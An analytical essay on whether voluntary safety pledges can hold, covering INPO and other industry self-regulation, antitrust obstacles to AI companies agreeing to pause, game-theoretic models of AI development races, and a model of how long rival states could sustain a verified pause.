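Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon found in 1999 that participants in the US Environmental Protection Agency's voluntary 33/50 programme reduced their toxic releases more than non-participants. But Vidovic and Khanna (2011), who tracked participation by individual facilities between 1991 and 1995, found little evidence that joining lowered emissions. The programme offered no specific reward for taking part and did not penalise firms that missed its goals.

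Comparisons like these measure only the effect of joining a voluntary programme, so they can miss one of its benefits. If firms cut emissions because they fear a new law that would apply to everyone, members and non-members will improve together, and membership will seem to make no difference.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They believed that another serious accident at any plant could destroy the whole industry. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described its methods in 2011.

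About 20 inspectors, many of them on loan from other utilities, examined each site every two years. They spent two weeks there and several more preparing and reviewing their findings, then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president privately revealed all the grades to the utilities' assembled chief executives. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why immediately, and a plant that received a 5 had to shut down.

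*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, notes that INPO has no legal authority over utilities. But the industry's mutual insurer charges less to cover plants with good INPO grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and might lose its coverage. No utility had left when the commission reported.

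INPO can also alert the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can order a plant to close. From late 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy INPO, whose concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant. A panel that INPO convened then criticised the owner's restart plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. According to the oil spill commission, the case established INPO's influence over the industry. But peer pressure alone had failed for years, and INPO prevailed only after the NRC closed the plant.

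*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair as saying that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Emergency shutdowns have become much rarer since INPO's founding, but nobody can say how much of that improvement is due to INPO. Every American nuclear utility belongs to it, so there are no non-members to compare, and the government tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island.

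INPO's confidentiality can also leave the public less informed about safety problems. INPO officials told GAO that utilities would be less candid if the public could read the reports. But GAO found that about 12 times in two years, the NRC did not issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

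Only one of the nine new companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026, Camacho reports. Another, Oklo, hopes to join, while Aalo Atomics says it is too early to commit fully. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect power plants less often, partly because it considers the industry's own safety culture so strong. That reasoning is risky if that culture depends partly on the regulator.

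### What seems to make the difference

| | Outside checks | Cost of falling short | Regulator's role | Effect on members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | None required | Possible expulsion, not used | Separate from the programme | No improvement in emissions, perhaps fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Audits of management systems | Loss of certification | Separate from the programme | Certification had no detectable effect |
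| 33/50 | Public emissions data | None | Ran the programme | Disputed, probably small |
| INPO | Detailed inspections by peers | Higher premiums, possible loss of insurance | Inspects plants itself and can close them | Probably large, but nobody can compare members with non-members |

Of these programmes, only INPO combined close inspection, a serious financial cost and a regulator ready to act. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the Tuck School of Business' overview of King's research, likewise links success to impartial checks and pressure from governments or campaigners. It adds that effective programmes have a forum for changing their rules.

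Programmes have also failed when the government relied on them instead of regulating. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. It abandoned the programme during the 2008 financial crisis, calling it "fundamentally flawed". The EPA held back from regulating coal ash while electricity companies followed a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

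These cases support the idea that self-regulation needs outside enforcement, but they can't show which part matters most, because INPO had all the parts at once. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists several of its unusual advantages in a presentation: one accident had transformed the industry, utilities mostly served separate regions, their technology was nearly identical, and they had few trade secrets to protect. With these advantages, the industry might have improved even under a weaker scheme, and a more competitive industry might never have agreed to INPO's.

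Researchers also tend to study famous successes and failures, which may not be typical. The 2005 certification requirement is a better test of a single feature because it added outside checks to an existing programme. Its disappointing result suggests that checks achieve little unless they cover the conduct that matters and failing them has serious consequences.

### When restraint becomes a cartel

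Antitrust law, which protects competition, may make it harder for an industry to adopt stronger penalties. King and Lenox note that the law often limits how competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. It is strictest about agreements to produce less.

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat some as illegal "per se", whatever the parties' reasons for making them. These usually include agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might also treat an agreement between AI companies to stop developing new models as illegal per se.

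Safety might not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is beneficial.

The features that make a promise binding therefore increase the legal risk. A company that decides by itself to pause has made no agreement, but it hasn't bound its rivals either. If several companies promise to notify one another, accept verification and pay for breaches, their pause is more credible, but a plaintiff can use those promises as proof of an agreement to restrict output. Companies that lose such a case can owe three times the damage they caused. Felstead thinks it would be safer for each company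 to sign a separate contract with a shared auditor. Some risk would remain, because one company's failed safety test would still halt its competitors' work.

In September 2026, a lawsuit accused four leading AI developers of illegally coordinating to slow development, which may have harmed their paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026).

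### What an exemption or a mandate would change

Existing law protects some cooperation between companies. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes a statute that requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. The statute doesn't cover agreements to restrict output. Another statute lets companies share information about cyber threats. Companies can also ask the Justice Department how it views a planned collaboration, though a favourable answer wouldn't stop state attorneys general from suing. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that such options give AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

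Representative Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed a broader exemption that would let companies coordinate delays to reduce AI security risks. Besides preventing lawsuits, an exemption like this could let courts enforce these agreements like any other contract, which they won't do if an agreement between competitors is illegal. Companies could then post deposits or agree in advance on damages for a breach.

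Companies could use the exemption to protect their profits. A pause that gives researchers time to make AI safer may also spare the leading companies the cost of competing, and outsiders can't easily tell which purpose matters more to those companies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a ruse. The Trump administration dismissed it as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Felstead suggests a narrower exemption that would let companies restrict output only in response to a specific danger, for a limited time and subject to review.

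Congress could instead require developers to stop when their models reach specified capabilities. Companies that obeyed would be following the law rather than conspiring, and the law would bind every developer within its reach, though Congress can't easily compel a foreign competitor to stop. Informal encouragement from officials gives companies much less protection against antitrust charges. In a 1940 case against oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials' approval didn't excuse price-fixing that Congress hadn't authorised.

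## Can safety pledges survive a race for a winner's prize?

A company that cuts corners in a race to develop a new technology may win nearly the whole market, while a chemical company that ignored its industry's code only saved some money. A crew that holds back in a shared fishery loses part of this year's catch and can change its mind next year, but a team that slows down in a race may never catch up. Races also differ in who bears the risk, since an accident may ruin only the careless team or may also harm its rivals and everyone else.

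### Rivalry, numbers and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early model of such a race. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in a disaster, which is worth nothing to anyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

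Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. By lowering its safety a little, by ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. But the team also adds ε/n to the risk of disaster, since it wins one time in n. These effects balance when each team's safety is

µ/(en),

or 1 if that figure is higher. With µ and e both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, the risk is zero, because losing to a successful rival is no longer so bad.

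Information about capability can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ equal to 2, the risk is zero when neither team knows any capabilities, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety. Safety inspections could therefore add to the danger if they also revealed how close a laboratory was to finishing.

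The teams in this model cannot bind themselves. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a solution but don't model them. The computer scientist The Anh Han and various co-authors later built a series of models that include them.

### The safe and the unsafe team

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled two teams racing to complete W steps of development. In each round, a safe team pays a cost c and completes one step, while an unsafe team pays nothing and completes s steps, where s is greater than 1. The teams also divide a small market benefit, b, each round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize, B, which the two share if they tie. A team that is unsafe in every round loses everything with probability p, and a team that is unsafe in half of them does so with probability p/2.

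The usual numbers are c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000. The prize, B, is so much larger than b and c that we can ignore b and c for now. Two safe teams take 100 rounds and share the prize, so each earns an average of 50 per round. An unsafe team finishes in about 67 rounds, so against a safe rival it would earn an average of 150 per round if it were sure to avoid disaster. If p is 0.6, a team's average payoffs per round are as follows.

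| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Team is safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Team is unsafe** | 60 | 30 |

These payoffs make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

### Where safety is better but loses

Two boundaries divide the possible levels of risk. Two safe teams each earn B/(2W) per round, and two unsafe teams each earn (1 − p)sB/(2W). Safety is therefore better for the teams collectively when

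p > 1 − 1/s.

The other boundary shows which behaviour spreads. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 teams that meet in pairs, usually copy whoever earns more and occasionally try something new. In a large population, the strategy that does better against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals tends to take over. A safe team earns B/(2W) against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team earns (1 − p)sB/W against a safe rival and half of that against an unsafe one. Safety therefore prevails when

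B/(2W) > (1 − p) × 3sB/(2W),

which simplifies to

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

When s is 1.5, the boundaries are about 0.33 and 0.78. The payoffs also show which game the teams are playing at each level of risk.

| Probability of disaster | Better for the two teams | The game | What prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | No dilemma | Unsafe |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | Safe | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
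| 0.67 to 0.78 | Safe | Stag hunt | Unsafe |
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Stag hunt | Safe |

When the risk is between 0.67 and 0.78, a believable promise would be enough without any penalty, but a team would need to be very confident that its rival will keep it. At a risk of 0.7, a team should be safe only if it thinks its rival is at least 82% likely to be safe too.

More competitors make the problem worse, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. With five teams, the upper boundary rises from 0.78 to 0.94, while the lower boundary stays at 0.33.

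Reciprocity doesn't help much in a short race. Han and colleagues added a strategy that starts out safe and then copies its rival's previous move. A team using it against an unsafe rival becomes unsafe in the second round, but by then it is half a step behind, and it stays behind when both move at the same speed. Reciprocity works better when the prize is so distant that the benefits in each round matter more than the prize. Safety can then prevail even at risks between 0.25 and 0.5, where the teams would earn more by being unsafe.

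That last result, like the claim that unsafe development can be better, depends on measuring payoffs per round. An unsafe team that finishes early gets credit for the time it saves, as if it could start another race immediately. If the teams cared only about the total prize, two safe teams would each expect B/2 and two unsafe teams would each expect (1 − p)B/2, so safety would be collectively better at any level of risk. The dilemma would then cover risks from 0 to 0.67. A useful technology is surely worth more if it arrives earlier, but it is an assumption that its value rises proportionately.

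### Punishing every risk-taker

One remedy is for safe teams to slow down unsafe ones. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which a safe team can reduce an unsafe rival's speed from the next round on by giving up some of its own. Strong sanctions helped even when they greatly slowed the team imposing them. When punishment cut both teams' speeds by 1.5, the race between them stopped, yet safety prevailed wherever it was collectively better, because an unsafe team gains nothing from meeting a punisher and punishers never need to punish each other.

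Sanctions that slow the rival a lot and the punisher only a little cause a different problem, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Suppose the risk is only 0.2, so that two unsafe teams earn 60 each and two safe ones earn 50 each. A punisher that gives up 0.3 of its own speed to cut an unsafe rival's by 1 moves at 0.7, while the rival moves at 0.5. The punisher wins the whole prize and averages about 70 per round. Punishers therefore take over the population, and every team earns 50 when it could have earned 60.

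A regulator could avoid this by punishing unsafe development only when the risk is above 0.33. But it would have to know the risk in advance, and people often learn how dangerous a technology is only after it is in wide use.

In the same study, some safe teams rewarded others by helping them move faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. These rewards avoided over-regulation because they never suppressed risk-taking where it was better. But a team that gives such rewards always earns less than a safe team that accepts them and gives none. In the range where safety needs help, punishment usually worked at least as well as rewards, except when a reward was expensive and its effect was much larger than its cost.

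### Pledging before the race starts

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes punishing teams for taking risks only if they have pledged to be safe. Before the race, each of two teams decides whether to sign a safety pledge, which takes effect only if both sign.

| Strategy | Signs? | If both have signed | If they haven't | Punishes a pledge-breaker? |
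|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing pledger (PS) | Yes | Safe | Unsafe | Yes |
| Non-punishing pledger (AS-in) | Yes | Safe | Unsafe | No |
| False pledger (AU-in) | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe | No |
| Safe outsider (AS-out) | No | – | Safe | No |
| Open risk-taker (AU-out) | No | – | Unsafe | No |

In the version with peer sanctions, a punishing pledger slows the violator but also loses some speed itself. In the version with institutional sanctions, a third party such as the European Union or the United Nations slows the violator without slowing the other team, so this version has no punishing pledgers.

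With peer sanctions, teams that openly took risks prevailed when the risk was below 0.33. Teams that pledged safety and punished violators prevailed in the lower part of the range where safety is better but would otherwise lose. At higher risks, teams that stayed safe without pledging prevailed. Teams were therefore mostly unsafe where taking risks was better for the group and mostly safe elsewhere, and nobody had to measure the risk first. Institutional sanctions gave similar results.

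An honest pledger that meets an open risk-taker is released from its promise, so both act unsafely and earn the same. The pledger therefore does better overall only if two pledgers earn more than two risk-takers do. At a risk of 0.6, two pledgers get 50 each and two risk-takers get 30 each, so pledging spreads. At a risk of 0.2, pledgers still get 50 each but risk-takers get 60, so open risk-taking spreads. The boundary is exactly 1 − 1/s, the point at which safety becomes collectively better. The promise works because it is conditional, like the "I will if you will" pledge in the two-party game. The sanction serves only to stop teams from signing in bad faith.

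Punishment doesn't always stop false pledging. Suppose a punisher must give up all its speed to cut a violator's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. The violator still wins, although it takes about 198 rounds. At a risk of 0.6, a false pledger's average payoff per round is about 20 against a punisher and 30 against another false pledger. A punishing pledger averages 50 against another punishing pledger and nothing against a false pledger, so the two strategies do about equally well when opponents are evenly mixed. At lower risks, false pledgers have the advantage. Han and colleagues found that false pledgers persisted when sanctions were inefficient.

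Another weakness of peer sanctions is that when everyone keeps the pledge, a team that would never punish does just as well as one that would. Non-punishing pledgers can therefore become common without anyone noticing. At a risk of 0.6, a false pledger gets a payoff of 60 when it meets one. An institution with its own duty to punish doesn't have this problem.

### Catching a violator in time

The pledge model assumes that a team sees a breach at once, at no cost, and that the sanction starts in the next round. As in the two-party game, a pledge can survive some undetected breaches. Suppose a caught violator gets nothing. At a risk of 0.6, cheating on an honest pledger brings 60 if nobody notices and complying brings 50, so a 17% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. At a risk of 0.4, undetected cheating brings 90, and deterring it takes at least a 44% chance of detection. Lower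 risk makes cheating more attractive, so monitoring has to be better.

Late detection is harder to deal with. An unsafe team gains half a step per round until someone notices. If an institution then cuts its speed to 0.5 while the honest team continues at 1, the honest team can still win provided that the breach comes to light within the first 50 rounds. If the honest team has to do the punishing itself and slows to 0.7, it has only about 36 rounds. After that the violator wins despite the sanction. This is the response window for a 100-step race, and it shrinks as the sanction gets weaker. If the sanction only takes away the violator's extra speed, leaving both teams at 1, the violator keeps any lead it has and wins. A useful sanction has to cost the violator its lead as well as its speed advantage. (States that hide a breach from one another raise the further problem of a lead that nobody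 knows about.)

It is also unclear what would slow a real competitor. Han and colleagues suggest reporting misconduct to the authorities and the media, or refusing to collaborate. Neither would do much to a leading company that needed little help from its rivals. A court or regulator could halt a project, but a foreign developer might be out of its reach. Han and colleagues think companies could enforce pledges through ordinary legal contracts, but in the United States, a contract that lets competitors slow one another's work would invite an antitrust lawsuit. Taking a company's money would be easier than slowing its work, and deposits have made participants in public-goods experiments keep their promises. However, a deposit large enough to outweigh a winner's prize might be more than any company could afford.

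### More than two teams, and only one race

Han and colleagues model pledges between two teams, which makes participation easier than it would be in practice, and leave pledges among more teams to later work. Suppose that five teams race at a risk of 0.6 and four of them bind themselves to be safe. The unsafe team expects 60 per round, and the other four get nothing. In the five-player contribution game, four contributors still got more than they would have without an agreement. A partial pact can be worth having when each contribution adds to the benefit, but not when one outsider can take the whole prize. In a race, the pledge would have to include every serious competitor or release its members when an outsider is unsafe.

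The assumption that teams imitate successful strategies is also questionable. It suits an industry in which many firms run many similar races and can see which strategies succeed. The race to build the most advanced AI has only a handful of leading developers and may not be repeated, so they have few earlier races to learn from. The upper boundary is still relevant to a single race, because it marks the point at which a team with no idea what its rival will do should act safely. But developers do have some idea of what their rivals will do, and a pledge is meant to improve it.

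Later work by the same group has relaxed some of the other simplifications. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of that work, describes a version with different patterns of contact between teams, which can change how they behave and what regulation they need. The overview also acknowledges that the models allow only fully safe or fully unsafe development. Most real decisions, such as how many weeks to spend testing a model, lie in between, which makes a breach of a pledge harder to define or prove.

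### When the accident harms everyone

In the basic model, a disaster hurts only the team that took the risk. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which the rival loses some or all of its earnings too. This changed very little in a short race, because a safe team losing to an unsafe one would have earned almost nothing anyway.

The model leaves out harm to people outside the race, which would matter much more. If a disaster does a dollar of damage to outsiders for every dollar of the prize it destroys, and s is 1.5, unsafe development is better for society only when the risk is below 0.17, about half the earlier figure. If the damage to outsiders is ten dollars, the limit falls to 0.03. Benefits to outsiders from getting the technology sooner would raise the limit again. Pledges don't correct for harm to outsiders, because two teams will sign only when safety is better for them. At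 a risk of 0.2, both would openly take the risk, and the public would bear most of the loss. What Han and colleagues call over-regulation could then be the right amount.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed human abilities across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, an AGI catastrophe would harm everyone, and each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, the industry spends more on speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good, because dropping out would not protect them from a rival's catastrophe.

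A firm that commits alone fares better in this model. According to a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), the university school where two of the economists work, rivals respond to a credible commitment to go slower by slowing down themselves, and all the firms can end up better off. In Han and colleagues' model, a team that is safe on its own loses to an unsafe rival. The two models differ in several ways, but one probable reason for the different results is that firms in the newer model can adjust their speed by degrees. A rival that can stay competitive at a slower speed can spend more on safety, which also protects it from catastrophe. A unilateral pledge is therefore more promising if competitors can see that it is real and fear the technology itself, rather than each believing that only the others will have accidents.

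### How people behave in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people recruited online played the race. Most of the rules came from the model. Players raced in pairs, and in each round each player chose to advance either one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. Each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. A winner who had always been unsafe then had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group, and one who had been unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

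| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 90% | 56% |

Players were therefore as willing to take risks when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, contrary to the experimenters' preregistered prediction. Under the rules the players read, two people who were always unsafe for nine rounds at a maximum risk of 90% could expect about 7 units each, while two who were always safe would get 59. At a maximum risk of 10%, two who were always unsafe could expect 61 units each, slightly more than the 59 for always being safe. People's general appetite for risk, which the experimenters measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either.

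The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice. In one analysis, the odds of a player choosing the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just been safe, the player who was ahead tended to choose more safely, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly less safe. All these patterns come from exploratory work done after the registered predictions had failed, so they need a new test.

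The experiment showed that unsafe behaviour can persist even when it is ruinous for everyone, but it had no pledges or sanctions, so it did not test whether a binding promise would stop that behaviour. If players do tend to copy each other's risk-taking, a pledge should be most useful before the first move. Early pledges may also matter because players who began with an unsafe choice were somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later.

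### Sharing the prize

Another approach is to make winning less valuable. Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, developers would promise to share a large part of any enormous profits from AI with society. The promise should be easier to obtain before anyone knows who will win, since most signatories will never have to pay.

How much giving away part of the prize would calm a race depends on who receives the money. The prize, B, appears in neither of the two boundaries, so taking the same share from any winner barely changes the choice between safe and unsafe development as long as the remaining prize is large. With the usual parameter values, a team that starts out safe and then copies its rival prevails when the risk is above 0.77. Giving away half the prize would lower that boundary only to 0.76. Giving away 90% would lower it to 0.70, and giving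 away 99% to 0.44, because the teams would then care more about the profits they earn along the way.

Sharing with the losing team works much better. If the loser receives a fraction r of whatever the winner gets, safety prevails when

p > 1 − 1/(s(3 − 4r)).

When s is 1.5, giving the loser a quarter of the prize lowers the boundary from 0.78 to 0.67. An equal split lowers it to 0.33 and removes the conflict between what is best for one team and what is best for both. Armstrong and colleagues' model also supports sharing the prize, since a team that benefits from its rival's success has less enmity towards it. But a clause that pays society at large would reassure a competitor only as far as the competitor expected to share in the benefits. It would do less to reassure one that wanted prestige, military power or control over how people use the technology.

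The winner would also have to keep its promise when it was richest and had the most to lose by paying. Han and colleagues note that the windfall clause would need substantial legal infrastructure, and they consider their own safety pledges easier to enforce. Enforcing a safety pledge requires catching a violator during the race, while its lead can still be taken away. A windfall payment is easier to observe, but someone has to collect it from a company that has already won.

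## How long could rival states hold to a pause in AI development?

A government can order its own AI developers to slow down, but not a rival country's. The usual objection to national restraint is therefore that the country will lose its lead to a foreign industry. Two proposals from 2026 try to answer this objection by having the rival slow down too.

The milder one comes from Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for companies to slow, but not stop, improving their models so that safety work can keep up. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and democracies would then seek agreement with authoritarian governments as far as they could verify it. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly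 because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), Amodei said in December 2026 that a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but doubted that it would last.

The other proposal, Plan A, goes much further. It appears in *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause AI development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040.

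In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models whether rival states could keep up a pause in AI development. Gan finds that the time available to respond to a secret breach shrinks as the pause goes on, even if both sides comply.

### A leader that pauses alone

In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind the leader. It advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month and so slows as the gap narrows.

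Gan gives a formula for the simple case in which the follower's own research moves at a constant speed. If u is the follower's initial progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, catching up takes

(1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

times as long as the leader's original head start. When diffusion supplies four fifths of the follower's progress, u is 4 and the answer is about 2.

The leader in this scenario could pause for up to 12 months and keep its lead, so the objection to national restraint is only partly right. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers that to 29%, and a joint 12-month pause lowers it to 27%. An agreement therefore matters mainly because it permits a longer pause, and a joint 24-month pause lowers the risk to 7%.

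These figures depend on the assumption that the first country to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field also ends the danger from the other country's AI, perhaps by intervening against it. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 79% even with a joint 24-month pause.

In this model, some national rules are worse than having no rule. A cap on the leader's monthly risk raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader most near the end of the race, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up with equally dangerous systems.

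### Why the response window shrinks

Suppose both countries have paused and the follower secretly restarts. This is a breakout, a secret or sudden breach meant to gain a decisive lead before the other side can respond. The leader has to discover it and restart its own programme before the follower overtakes. The leader's response window is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart.

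The pause freezes both countries' AI models, so the visible gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips to serve customers. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research has diminishing returns, so research capacity doubles every 12 months. A secret programme that starts later therefore starts with more capacity. With no restart delay, the window is 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years.

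An inspection system that takes ten months to discover a breakout can therefore be fast enough on the day the pause begins and too slow to be useful a year later, even if its performance hasn't changed.

The window in Gan's model shrinks because computing power grows. If the agreement also froze the supply of chips, the window would stop shrinking, but countries would give up a good deal of ordinary commercial AI.

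### Enough monitoring to deter, at a price both will pay

Gan's example gives each country these payoffs.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

These payoffs come from assumptions about what each country values. Survival is worth 1 and strategic control is worth 4, which the two countries split equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth (1 − 0.1) × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, while a successful breakout is worth (1 − 0.2) × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that achieves it.

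Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a country that discovers a breakout in time restarts its own programme, and both end up with the 1.0 they would get from racing. The detection rule that applies to other agreements then gives the probability of timely detection that deters a breakout:

(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 0.32.

This takes more monitoring when the window is shorter. If inspectors make an average of m discoveries a month about a secret programme, the chance of at least one in a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). That chance is 32% when mw is 0.383. A 12-month window therefore requires m to be about 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average, and a 6-month window requires twice that rate.

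Monitoring also has an upper limit. It lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and a joint pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, about 0.056. The two limits meet at a critical window of 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | What each country has left |
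|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

By month 24, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but each country would be better off racing and getting 1.0.

Deterrence in this sense is a low standard, because at the threshold 68% of breakouts would succeed. Neither country would attempt one, since the gamble is worth no more than complying, but that gives little reassurance to a government that doubts its rival will calculate correctly. Cutting the success rate to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause.

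Even affordable monitoring doesn't guarantee cooperation. A country that expects its rival to break out gets a payoff of 1.0 by advancing too. If it pauses, it gets 1.0 when it discovers the breakout in time and 0.6 when it doesn't. Both countries racing is therefore still an equilibrium, and monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into something close to a stag hunt.

### What would make the pause last longer

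Each row below changes one of Gan's inputs and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research | 25.5 |

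Halving the cost of monitoring lets the agreement hold for nearly all of the 36-month pause in the example. After month 31.8, a breakout would no longer have time to succeed before the scheduled restart. Doubling the cost lengthens the critical window to 13.8 months, longer than the 12 months available on the first day.

Under matched safety research, the follower commits to doing as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this along with the pause. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during and after a compliant 36-month pause by about a third. Applying that reduction to the game raises the value of a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to break out and willing to pay more for monitoring, so the critical window falls to 5.4 months.

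Plan A includes a harsher remedy, "mutually assured compute destruction". *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast* explains that the parties would place or build large data centres so that the chips could be disabled or destroyed if the deal collapsed. If a country whose breakout was detected ended up with 0 instead of 1.0 in Gan's example, the required chance of detection would fall from 32% to 22% and the critical window to about 4.4 months, so the agreement would last until roughly month 30. This works only if the other country would carry out the threat, and it might hesitate if it had to lose its own data centres too.

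### Rivals that are nearly level

The closer the two countries are, the less time each has to respond. Gan's follower depends heavily on diffusion, which diminishes as the follower approaches a leader that has stopped. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could advance without relying on diffusion. If it were still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement could begin at the original cost of monitoring, and at half that cost an agreement could begin but would last only about five months by Gan's formula for this case.

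If the two states are also level in capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating state ahead. How long cooperation can last then depends on how big a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead takes as much progress as a country makes in the first 12 months at full speed, cooperation can last until month 12.4. If six months' worth is enough, cooperation can't start.

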